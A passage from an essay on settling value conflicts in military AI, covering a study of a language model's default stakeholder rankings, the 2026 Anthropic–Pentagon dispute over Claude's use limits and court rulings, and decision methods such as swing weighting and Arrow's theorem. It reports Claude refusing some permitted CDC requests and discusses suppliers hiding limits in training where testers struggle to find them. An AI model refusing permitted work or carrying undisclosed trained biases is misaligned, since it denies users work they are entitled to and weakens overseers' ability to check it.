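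Before alignment training, shareholders came first in 69% of rankings and customers in 8%. Afterwards, shareholders came first in 28% and customers in 42%. The average weight of shareholders fell from 0.28 to 0.20, while that of customers rose from 0.21 to 0.27. The total distance from equal weights barely changed, from 0.316 to 0.300, so training mostly replaced a bias towards shareholders with one towards customers.

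This task measured only the default ranking. Park didn't test whether an instruction to put employees first would change it, which is what a buyer would most want to know.

None of these scenarios is military, and governments may use specially trained versions, so the percentages don't indicate how a model would rank a wounded soldier against a family under the flight path. The test is still well suited to military use. In the earlier example of three evacuation flights, the medical command could ask a model 50 times to rank the wounded, the crew and the civilians below. It could then give the model its own priorities and check whether the ranking matches them. If it doesn't, the model's advice isn't based on the weights the command wrote down. The command would have to repeat the test after every update, because a new version can have different defaults.

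A default that is hard to change can sometimes protect the people affected. For example, a model that can't easily be made to put enemy patients last would protect them better than one that an army has tuned to match a biased medic's decisions.

### The dispute over Claude

A supplier can also set limits openly, in its terms of use. In 2026 such limits led to a public fight between Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, and the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the undisputed facts.

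American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic's terms for the defence department always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the department asked for a term that would allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions. By January 2026 the terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence.

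On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it did not, he said, the department would label it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second implies that it is essential to national security.

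Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. The formal designation followed on 3 March. A day later Emil Michael, the department's negotiator, emailed Amodei new contract language and wrote that the two sides were "very close".

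Hegseth said that the department needs Claude "for every LAWFUL purpose" and that Anthropic wanted "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Michael worried that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation, and said that one of its executives had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an earlier one. He also said that Anthropic's leaders had told the department in December that it would have to call them in real time for an exception to a limit. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the department has said it doesn't intend to use Claude for either prohibited purpose.

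Amodei said that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. But he argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI allows surveillance that lawmakers didn't anticipate when they wrote existing law. He also offered to help the department move to another supplier.

### Two rulings under two laws

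Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on nearly all its claims on 27 August. The law in that case covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and Lin found that it concerns covert acts, not open bargaining over a contract. She also found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that her order permanently blocks the measures before her court but leaves the department free to choose another supplier.

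The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises the opinion. The 2018 law at issue covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. The majority accepted that Anthropic means well, but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". It also found that the department had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI safety. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, read "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage" and concluded that it doesn't cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

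The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law, so the department's exclusion of Claude under the 2018 law remains in force. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court hadn't decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) judged in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree to rehear the case.

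### Who should decide which uses are allowed?

An elected government answers to voters, legislators and courts for how it uses force, while a company answers mainly to its owners and customers. If every supplier could forbid lawful uses, the limits on an army would depend on which products it happened to buy. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, makes the related argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a force faces when the supplier of a critical system reserves control over lawful uses. If Michael's account of the December meeting is right, the phone call is a good example, because a unit under attack can't wait for a company's permission.

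This is a strong argument for letting the government set its own terms and buy elsewhere, which Anthropic accepted. It doesn't justify barring contractors from unrelated business with the company, and the government's lawyers conceded that Hegseth had no legal authority to do so. Requiring uses to be lawful also restricts the government less than it seems to. If legislators wrote a surveillance law before AI could combine scattered records on millions of people, the law may not cover that practice, and a contract that allows every lawful use would then allow it too.

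Anthropic had two arguments, and they don't support both limits equally well. One is that a company may refuse work it considers wrong. This argument is easy to accept when the customer has alternatives, and Hegseth told Anthropic that many other vendors had never raised such concerns. It would be harder to accept if only one supplier could do the job, or if a supplier agreed to a use and then objected during an operation.

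The other argument for supplier restrictions is that the supplier knows its product's weaknesses. This argument is strong for autonomous weapons, where reliability is the main issue. The army can check the supplier's claim with its own tests, and the restriction should lapse if a later model passes them. The argument is weaker for surveillance. Anthropic did warn that Claude might collect more information about Americans than a user intended, but its main concern was what a government should be able to know about its citizens, and an AI company has no special authority on that.

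People abroad had chosen neither party. The surveillance limit protected only Americans, and the same terms allowed analysis of foreign intelligence. The weapons limit could protect people anywhere, but only from systems that kill without a human decision. A system that recommends targets to an officer, as in the war with Iran, would probably comply with both limits. So even if Anthropic had won on both, people living near such targets would have gained little protection.

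That family wasn't represented in court either. When the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the exclusion, it weighed the financial risk to "a single private company" against judicial interference in how the department obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Retired officers, technology associations, civil-liberties groups and Catholic theologians filed briefs, but the docket lists no organisation of civilians abroad.

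### Limits in the contract, the software and the model

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes three layers of protection around Claude, and they differ in who controls them.

| Where the limit is | Who can see it | Who can contest it | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | Both parties, and the public if someone publishes it | The buyer, in negotiations or in court | Both parties together |
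| Surrounding software, such as a filter | Whoever runs it, and users when it blocks them | Users, by reporting blocked requests | Whoever controls the installation |
| Training | Nobody directly, though testers can infer it from answers | The buyer, if tests reveal it | The maker, by training a new version |

The two disputed limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't see the department's requests to Claude and had no technical means of enforcing its terms. The software surrounding the commercial version can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene, but in Claude Gov, the version for national security work, it only records risk scores, which Anthropic can't read.

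When a model refuses a request, the user knows that a limit exists. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version, which refused some of its requests. Anthropic learned of the problem and worked with the government and its partners to fix it. A bias trained into how a model ranks stakeholders is much harder to notice, because the user gets a fluent answer with nothing obviously missing.

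The courts emphasised different facts about training. Lin found that Anthropic can't alter or shut down a model once the department has installed it, and that the department tests each new version first. The D.C. Circuit majority replied that the department can't rely on systems "trapped in amber" and will need new versions, which Anthropic shapes through training. Both points are correct, but the majority's applies to any supplier that trains its own models, and the government conceded in California that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model. The remaining objection was distrust of Anthropic itself. The government's lawyers also said they feared that the company would secretly change the model whatever the contract allowed, so Anthropic couldn't have removed that fear by accepting the "all lawful uses" term.

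Testing can reduce the risk but not eliminate it. Even if a model gives the same answer 50 times out of 50, it could still answer differently about 7% of the time, according to Park's statistical method. To show with 95% confidence that a fault occurs less than once in 1,000 answers, testers would need about 3,000 fault-free answers. They would also have to anticipate the situation that triggers the fault.

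Punishing a company for an open restriction might lead another supplier to sign any contract and leave its limits in the model's training without disclosing them. The D.C. Circuit's reading of "manipulate" might cover that too, but the department would first have to discover the limits.

A force could avoid some of this dependence by training an open model itself, and would then be responsible for the defaults. If it buys a commercial model, it could ask the maker to state in writing how the model was trained to rank conflicting interests, and to let the force keep the old version until it has tested the new one. The two sides could also agree on exceptions before an operation, so that nobody has to call the company during it. If the maker published its ranking, people outside both organisations could also object to it, as patients' groups did with the transplant scores.

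## What each way of settling a conflict assumes

Every rule for settling a value conflict rests on assumptions that some stakeholders may reject, so outsiders who saw a model's ranking of stakeholders could object to the rule behind it as well as to the order. In an invented example for comparing the rules, an army buys a planning system after a ceasefire to recommend which mined areas its engineers should clear first. Design X puts roads first, design Y farmland and design Z houses. The engineers, the local farmers and the families waiting to go home each want a different design.

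### Weights and scales

A weighted sum of different people's interests assumes that one person's gain can be measured against another's loss. The economist Lionel Robbins doubted this in the 1930s, because nobody can observe whether a farmer's disappointment is greater than a soldier's relief. Designers can partly avoid the problem by scoring things that anyone can count, such as injuries. But a count can miss how much a loss matters to the people affected, since losing a hectare of farmland is far worse for a family that owns only one.

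Weights cause problems even when one person makes the choice alone. In slides published by KNVI, the Dutch association of information professionals, van de Poel uses a table to score three AI systems on privacy, with a weight of 3, and explainability (how well people can understand the output), with a weight of 2. In the last column, he multiplies every explainability score by 1.25.

| System | Privacy | Explainability | Total | Total after stretching |
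|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 | 17 | 17.5 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 15 | 16.5 |
| C | 2 | 5 | 16 | 18.5 |

A wins on the original scale and C wins on the stretched one, although the information about the systems is the same. Any stretch of more than an eighth changes the winner from A to C. Van de Poel warns in his slides that the outcome depends on the measurement scale, and that calculating is not necessarily more objective.

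No set of weights makes B win, although it is the only system without a low score. The maximin rule would pick B because its worst score is 3, against 1 for A and 2 for C. But that assumes a 3 for privacy is better than a 1 for explainability. If the explainability scale ran to 20 instead of 5, A's worst score would be 4 and A would win. ACAS X largely avoids this problem because it applies the rule to several threats of the same kind, all of them collisions. The rule also rules out any loss in the worst score, however large the gain elsewhere.

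Swing weighting ties each weight to a definite range of outcomes. Suppose the feasible mine-clearance plans prevent between 15 and 35 injuries in the first year and free between 0 and 10,000 hectares of farmland. The analyst asks a stakeholder to imagine a plan that is worst on both measures and say which measure they would rather raise from worst to best. If they choose injuries, that improvement, or swing, gets 100 points. They might then judge the farmland swing to be worth 80. Dividing by the total of 180 gives weights of 0.56 and 0.44. Each prevented injury is worth 100/20 = 5 points and each 1,000 hectares is worth 8, so the stakeholder would accept 625 fewer hectares of freed farmland to prevent one more injury.

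Now suppose another analyst draws the injury scale from 0 to 50 but keeps the same weights. One injury is then worth only 250 hectares instead of 625. A plan that prevents 30 injuries and frees 2,000 hectares used to beat one that prevents 20 and frees 6,000, but now it loses. If the analyst asks the swing question again, a consistent stakeholder will give the longer injury swing 250 points instead of 100, and one injury will still be worth 625 hectares.

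Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, found that people adjust their weights too little when an attribute's range changes. The analyst should therefore read the implied trade back to stakeholders ("one injury for 625 hectares") and ask whether they accept it. General questions about importance, which are common in the analytic hierarchy process, are riskier because each person may imagine a different range.

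### Thresholds and priority orders

A threshold avoids trade-offs, but it can make a small difference near the limit decisive. Suppose the planner rejects any plan with more than 5 expected injuries among the army's engineers. One plan has 5.0 and prevents 40 injuries among residents, while another has 5.1 and prevents 200. The planner rejects the second, so a tenth of an injury to the engineers outweighs 160 injuries to residents. The planner also gives no weight to an increase in the engineers' expected injuries from 1 to 5. Casualty limits have the same fault.

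People still defend thresholds for rights because a threshold allows no exceptions, whatever the benefit. The ban on targeting civilians works this way. Similarly, an army could clear fields faster by forcing prisoners to do the work, but a threshold would rule this out however large the harvest. Nozick called such limits side constraints.

This defence works better for some thresholds than for others. Forcing prisoners into a minefield differs in kind from hiring volunteers, so a line between them isn't arbitrary. A limit of 5.0 expected injuries is harder to defend this way, because 5.1 differs from it only in degree. For risks that vary by degree, designers could use a penalty that rises steeply near the limit, or use the limit only to trigger a review.

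A priority order jumps even more often. If preventing injuries ranks first, a plan that prevents 30.1 injuries beats one that prevents 30.0, however much farmland the second plan frees. Software estimates hardly ever tie exactly, so the lower-ranked aims almost never affect the choice. The planner could treat small differences as ties, for example by ignoring differences of less than 2 injuries and then preferring the plan that frees more land.

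| Plan | Injuries prevented | Hectares freed |
|---|---|---|
| North | 30 | 1,000 |
| Centre | 28.5 | 2,000 |
| South | 27 | 3,000 |

Centre beats North and South beats Centre, because each pair counts as a tie on injuries. But North beats South because it prevents 3 more injuries. The psychologist Amos Tversky got people to choose in circles like this in *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969). Sorting injuries into fixed bands would remove the circle but bring back a jump at the edge of each band.

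Many thresholds also come from technical codes, where their origin is easy to forget. An article by Little, Barney and Hink, reprinted in PDH Academy's *Engineering Ethics* (2014), retells the philosopher Andrew Feenberg's example of access for disabled people. Designers first resisted ramps and lowered kerbs as inefficient. After American law required access and building codes adopted it, ramps became a routine part of engineering. Little, Barney and Hink suggest that engineers search their codes for items that reflect past politics and ask whether they are still appropriate. The altitude cut-off for collision warnings would have been worth checking in this way.

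Some thresholds exclude people without anyone intending it. Boshuijzen-van Burken (2023), in *Value Sensitive Design for Autonomous Weapon Systems*, describes Zoom's virtual backgrounds, which could help users hide signs of poverty in their homes. The software needed a minimum contrast between face and background, so some darker-skinned users disappeared. A planner that recognises people in drone footage could fail in the same way, with much worse results.

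### Votes that go in a circle

The army could instead let the three groups vote on the designs.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers | X (roads) | Y (farmland) | Z (houses) |
| Farmers | Y | Z | X |
| Families | Z | X | Y |

With one vote per group, X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, each by two votes to one. Each group's ranking is sensible, but no design beats both of the others. If the groups vote on two designs and then put the winner against the third, the design that enters last wins, so an official who sets the order of the votes can choose the result.

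A Borda count doesn't help here, because all three designs tie. Its winner can also change when a losing option is removed. Suppose a first place earns 2 points and a second place earns 1, and three people rank X, Y, Z while two rank Y, Z, X. Y wins with 7 points against 6 for X. If the army withdraws Z, which nobody ranked first, X beats Y by three votes to two. A supplier could exploit this by adding a weak option to the list.

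Kenneth Arrow (1950) showed in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* that no clever new voting rule can remove all such faults. In its now standard form, his theorem concerns rules that turn individual rankings into a joint one. If there are at least three options and two or more voters (but finitely many), no rule meets all of these conditions:

| Condition | What it requires | An arrangement that gives it up |
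|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted rankings | The rule works whatever rankings people hold | Voting only where opinions fall along a line |
| Coherence | The joint ranking covers every pair and has no circles | Ordinary majority voting |
| Unanimity | If everyone prefers X to Y, so does the joint ranking | A ranking fixed in a manual, whatever people want |
| Independence | The joint order of X and Y depends only on how people order those two | Borda count |
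| No dictator | No one person's preferences always prevail | Leaving the decision to the commander |

A common proof uses the three rankings above. A group is decisive if its shared preference always prevails. Everyone together is decisive, by unanimity. Any decisive group with more than one member can be split in two. The proof considers the case where one part ranks the designs like the engineers, the other ranks them like the farmers, and everyone outside the group ranks them like the families.

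Both parts prefer Y to Z, so the joint ranking puts Y above Z. If the joint ranking also puts X above Z, the engineers' part has prevailed alone, because only it prefers X to Z. If not, Z is at least level with X, and since Y is above Z, Y is also above X. The farmers' part has then prevailed alone, because only it prefers Y to X.

A further step uses independence and unanimity to prove that a part that prevails alone on one pair of options prevails on every pair, so one of the two parts is decisive by itself. Splitting the decisive part repeatedly eventually leaves a single person, the dictator.

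Maarten Franssen (2005) argued in *Arrow's Theorem, Multi-criteria Decision Problems and Multi-attribute Preferences in Engineering Design* that the theorem also applies when values take the place of voters. A designer who knows only how each option ranks on safety, speed and fairness faces the same impossibility. A priority order then makes its top-ranked value the dictator. The no-worse rule for ACAS X lacks coherence because it leaves two designs unranked whenever each is better than the other on some measure.

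### Ways out of Arrow's theorem

The theorem rules out a procedure that works for every possible set of rankings, so a particular project may still avoid the problem. One way is to collect more information than rankings, such as scores. Suppose each group scores every design from 0 to 10. The engineers give X 10, Y 9 and Z 0. The farmers give Y 10, Z 2 and X 0, and the families give Z 10, X 3 and Y 0. Y wins with 19 points, because the engineers like it almost as much as their favourite.

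Adding up points assumes that 9 points from an engineer mean as much as 9 from a farmer. It also rewards exaggeration. If the engineers pretend that Y is worth nothing to them, Y drops to 10 points and X wins with 13. Asking about concrete trades, such as injuries against hectares, makes exaggeration easier to notice.

Circles also can't arise when the groups disagree only about a single quantity and each group likes an option less the further it is from that group's ideal. If the engineers want 70% of the work to go to roads, the families 50% and the farmers 20%, then 50% beats every other share in a majority vote. The economist Duncan Black described this pattern in 1948. A decision about one setting, such as the penalty for an alert, could fit it fairly well, but circles can easily return when the groups decide two or more settings at once.

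Bargaining is another option. In *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), John Nash proposed the agreement that maximises the product of the parties' gains over what each would get if talks failed. Suppose engineers and residents have to divide 100 days of clearance work and each simply wants more days. If both would get nothing without an agreement, they split the days equally. If the engineers would still get 40 days and the residents none, they split the remaining 60 equally, which gives the engineers 70 days and the residents 30.

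Nash's solution doesn't require anyone to compare the parties' satisfaction, but it gives more to the party with more bargaining power. People living near a target usually have little, because they can't withhold anything the army needs. Law can improve their position by raising their fallback. If a treaty guaranteed the residents 20 days, the same rule would give them 40 and the engineers 60. The split would still be far from equal, and the guarantee only helps if someone enforces it.

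### Options that no single score can rank

Suppose the planner has to choose between farmland that would put 300 people back to work and the village cemetery, where families want to bury those who died in the war. Some philosophers would say that livelihood and mourning are incommensurable, meaning that no common scale measures both. The small-improvement argument, which Ronald de Sousa used in *The Good and the True* (1974) and Joseph Raz and Ruth Chang later developed, supports this view:

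1. Clearing the farmland is not better than clearing the cemetery, and clearing the cemetery is not better than clearing the farmland.
2. Clearing slightly more farmland, so that 302 people can work, is better than clearing the original farmland.
3. Clearing the larger farmland is still not better than clearing the cemetery.
4. If the original farmland and the cemetery were equally good, anything better than the original farmland would also be better than the cemetery.
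5. The original farmland and the cemetery are therefore not equally good.
6. So neither is better, and they are not equally good either.

If this is right, no single score can represent the comparison. Unequal scores would make one option better, which contradicts the opening premise. If the scores were equal, the larger farmland would score higher than the cemetery, so two extra jobs would settle the matter. Software that gives every plan a total score therefore has to misdescribe the choice.

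Critics usually attack the claim that neither option is better. Perhaps one is better and people can't tell, or perhaps "better" is vague, like "bald", and borderline cases have no definite answer. Ignorance is a good explanation when nobody knows how many people would use the cemetery. It is less convincing when the village knows everything relevant and still can't decide. Chang (2002) argues in *The Possibility of Parity* that such options are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal.

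A designer can improve the software without settling this dispute. The software could use a range of weights instead of one, and show both plans whenever the top-ranked plan changes within that range. Someone accountable for the decision would then choose and give a reason. They should also keep to that choice, because switching between such options can do harm. An army could switch from sparing a large area of farmland to sparing a cemetery, since neither plan is better, and later switch to sparing a smaller area of farmland for the same reason. The last plan would be plainly worse than the first.

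### Thinking again and trying harder

Van de Poel also describes ways to settle a conflict without calculating which option is best. Designers can reason about what a value is for, then respecify it by translating it into a different requirement. He calls this "think again" in his slides. If freedom in a car means the absence of any constraint, even a seat-belt alarm reduces it. But if freedom matters because it lets people make considered choices, an alarm that reminds a forgetful driver hardly conflicts with it.

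In one real case, governments banned the refrigerator coolant CFC 12 because it damaged the ozone layer. Manufacturers first preferred to replace it with HFC 134a, which doesn't burn but contributes strongly to global warming. Engineers had translated safety into a requirement that the coolant not catch fire. Greenpeace then persuaded a former East German manufacturer to use a flammable coolant, and the design obtained a safety certificate because the refrigerator as a whole was unlikely to explode. Other European manufacturers followed. The manufacturers had respecified safety as a low risk of explosion, which was closer to what users cared about.

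Respecifying a value can also be a way of abandoning it. An army could remove the conflict between speed and verification by counting a target as verified once it appears in a database. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson warned in 1998 that people who change a moral code to avoid dilemmas make it less demanding. A useful check is to ask whether the people the old requirement protected would accept the new one. A refrigerator's owner probably would, but a family living in the blast radius of an outdated target would not accept that a database entry counts as verification.

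In the same slides, "try harder" means innovating to find a design that eases the conflict. After a flood killed more than 1,800 people in the Netherlands in 1953, the government planned to close off the Eastern Scheldt estuary. Environmentalists and fishermen objected that a dam would destroy its tidal waters. In 1972 a group of students proposed a barrier that stays open in normal weather and closes when a storm threatens. It was probably a little less safe than a solid dam but much better for nature, and a little worse for nature than no barrier but much safer. *Safe by Design Regulation for Academic Experimentation and Value Conflicts* explains that this approach can work only if the values conflict because of what is technically possible at present, and not in themselves.

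### Moral overload

Van den Hoven, Lokhorst and van de Poel (2012), in *Engineering and the Problem of Moral Overload*, argue that engineers have a duty to look for such designs. They take the term "moral overload" from the economist Timur Kuran. It occurs when each of a person's values sets a minimum and no available option meets every minimum. Even a justified choice then leaves a moral residue, because the person has left a duty unfulfilled.

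A commander may be right to clear the roads first and still owe the farmers something. Kuran observed that people often make up for a moral loss by doing more than they have to the next time. A planner could support this by recording which group lost each time, so that the same group doesn't lose every season.

The philosopher Ruth Marcus proposed that people have a duty, before a conflict arises, to act so that if they ought to do two things, they can do both. Van den Hoven and colleagues think new technology can help people fulfil this duty. For example, a baby monitor lets a parent visit the neighbours and still look after the child. In their military example, a state has to destroy an enemy's weapons and avoid killing bystanders, and precise or non-lethal weapons might let it do both. They add that someone has to establish independently whether such weapons work as promised.

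Even if a weapon works, the promise may fail if the army then strikes more often. Van den Hoven and colleagues recognise similar limits in farming. Innovations raised the grain harvest per hectare but lowered it per unit of energy, and no new crop will fix hunger caused by how people distribute food and land.

An innovation can also ease a conflict for one group at another's expense. Boshuijzen-van Burken compares two kinds of safety catch. Many rifles have a separate lever that the soldier must move before firing, while some pistols have the catch built into the trigger. The built-in catch protects the user and bystanders by preventing accidental shots, but it removes the short delay that the lever imposes, which might have saved the person in front of the gun. A designer who lists the value simply as "safety" will miss this loss.

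Earlier decisions can address some conflicts better than a new device can. *Ethics in the COVID-19 pandemic* points out that governments had made dilemmas more likely by cutting health budgets beforehand. Similarly, an army that dismisses the staff who track where civilians live creates a conflict between speed and care that it could have reduced in peacetime.

### Searching for designs that several groups accept

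Designers can search for compromises systematically instead of waiting for a flash of inspiration like the students'. *Value-focused modelling to generate alternatives* (Bergup, Finke and colleagues, 2026) shows how, in a study of supplying a university campus in Bochum, Germany, with carbon-free energy. The campus uses about as much energy as 12,000 households.

Bergup and colleagues used an optimisation method that accepts a limited loss on the modeller's chosen measure and looks for designs that differ as much as possible. An ordinary optimisation model would return only the best design on that measure. They interviewed stakeholders about their objectives and used the answers to steer the search towards differences people cared about. They then evaluated the resulting 691 designs against the preferences of eleven stakeholders from different parts of the institution. This showed which ranges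 were acceptable for the system's options, and where the stakeholders agreed and conflicted.

In the mine-clearance example, suppose the engineers accept any plan that gives roads 30% to 60% of the work, the farmers accept 10% to 40%, and the families accept 20% to 50%. All three groups accept 30% to 40%. They can settle on a plan in that range without adding one group's satisfaction to another's or agreeing on why the plan is good.

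Overlapping ranges can mislead when a plan has several features. Suppose the engineers accept 40% for roads without night work, or 30% with it. The farmers accept 30% without night work, or 40% with it. Each group accepts both percentages, and each accepts some plans with night work and some without, but no complete plan is acceptable to both. The designers therefore have to compare whole designs, which is a good reason to generate hundreds of them.

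The method doesn't remove the earlier problems. Each stakeholder still has to weigh several measures, so a stretched scale can distort their answers. A group can also narrow its range to gain an advantage, and someone has to decide how much worse than the best option a "near-optimal" one can be. In wartime the search will often find no overlap, because the people at risk may not accept any strike. But it could still find strikes that are only slightly worse for the army and spare many more civilians, which reporting only the single best design would hide.

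### Are preferences moral reasons?

Suppose most villagers want the quarter where an ethnic minority lives cleared last. Swing weighting would measure this preference precisely, a vote would confirm it, and a search for overlap might find several plans that satisfy the majority, but none of these results would make it right to clear that quarter last. Jacobs and Huldtgren (2018), in *Why value sensitive design needs ethical commitments*, discuss the objection that value sensitive design has no method for distinguishing genuine moral values from stakeholders' mere preferences. *Bridging the Theory-Practice Gap* reports the related criticism that the approach can't justify its trade-offs.

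Jacobs and Huldtgren want designers to add an ethical theory, preferably a mid-level one, which lies between a general doctrine such as utilitarianism and verdicts on single cases. The principles of medical ethics, such as avoiding harm and respecting patients' choices, are an example. A principle of equal treatment would let the designers reject the villagers' preference without first deciding which general doctrine is true.

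But people disagree about theories as well as about roads and houses. A supplier that picks a theory may impose its own views while making them look more respectable. Mid-level principles also conflict, so the designers would still need to weigh them or set limits.

Preferences also matter morally in some cases. If the families would rather wait a year than have soldiers enter their homes, that is a strong reason to wait, because the homes are theirs. The villagers' wish about the minority's quarter is different because it concerns how the army should treat other people. A theory is most useful for telling such cases apart and ruling out some options. Preferences can carry much more weight in choosing among the options that remain. War is an easier case than most in this respect, because states have already agreed on principles such as distinction and precaution.

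### Decisions that designers can't hand over

Seth Baum (2020) argues in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* that designers can't avoid choosing values by building a system that learns them from society, because society has no single view to learn. Before the system can learn anything, designers have to decide whose views count, how to measure them and how to combine them. Baum calls these decisions standing, measurement and aggregation.

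If the army told a language model to work out what the villagers want, that instruction would already exclude refugees who might return. The model would need data on the villagers' views, perhaps from social media messages, which would favour people with phones. It would also need a rule for combining those views, and the groups' votes and points have already produced different results from the same disagreement. If stakeholders chose the rule, someone would still have to decide who takes part in that choice and how.

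Choosing an ethical theory doesn't avoid these decisions either. Baum points out that approaches that don't rely on society's views face similar questions, such as whether to count future generations. Even with a principle of equal treatment, someone has to decide whom it covers. LaCroix argues that because design alone can't settle such questions, institutions have to keep managing them and give affected communities a way to contest the answers.

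These choices are unavoidable, but they need not be arbitrary. The army can run the planner with and without the refugees, with points and with votes, and compare the results. If the path to the school comes first every time, the engineers can start digging there without agreement on a rule. If the cemetery moves from second place to ninth, the army should say which assumption moved it and who chose that assumption.
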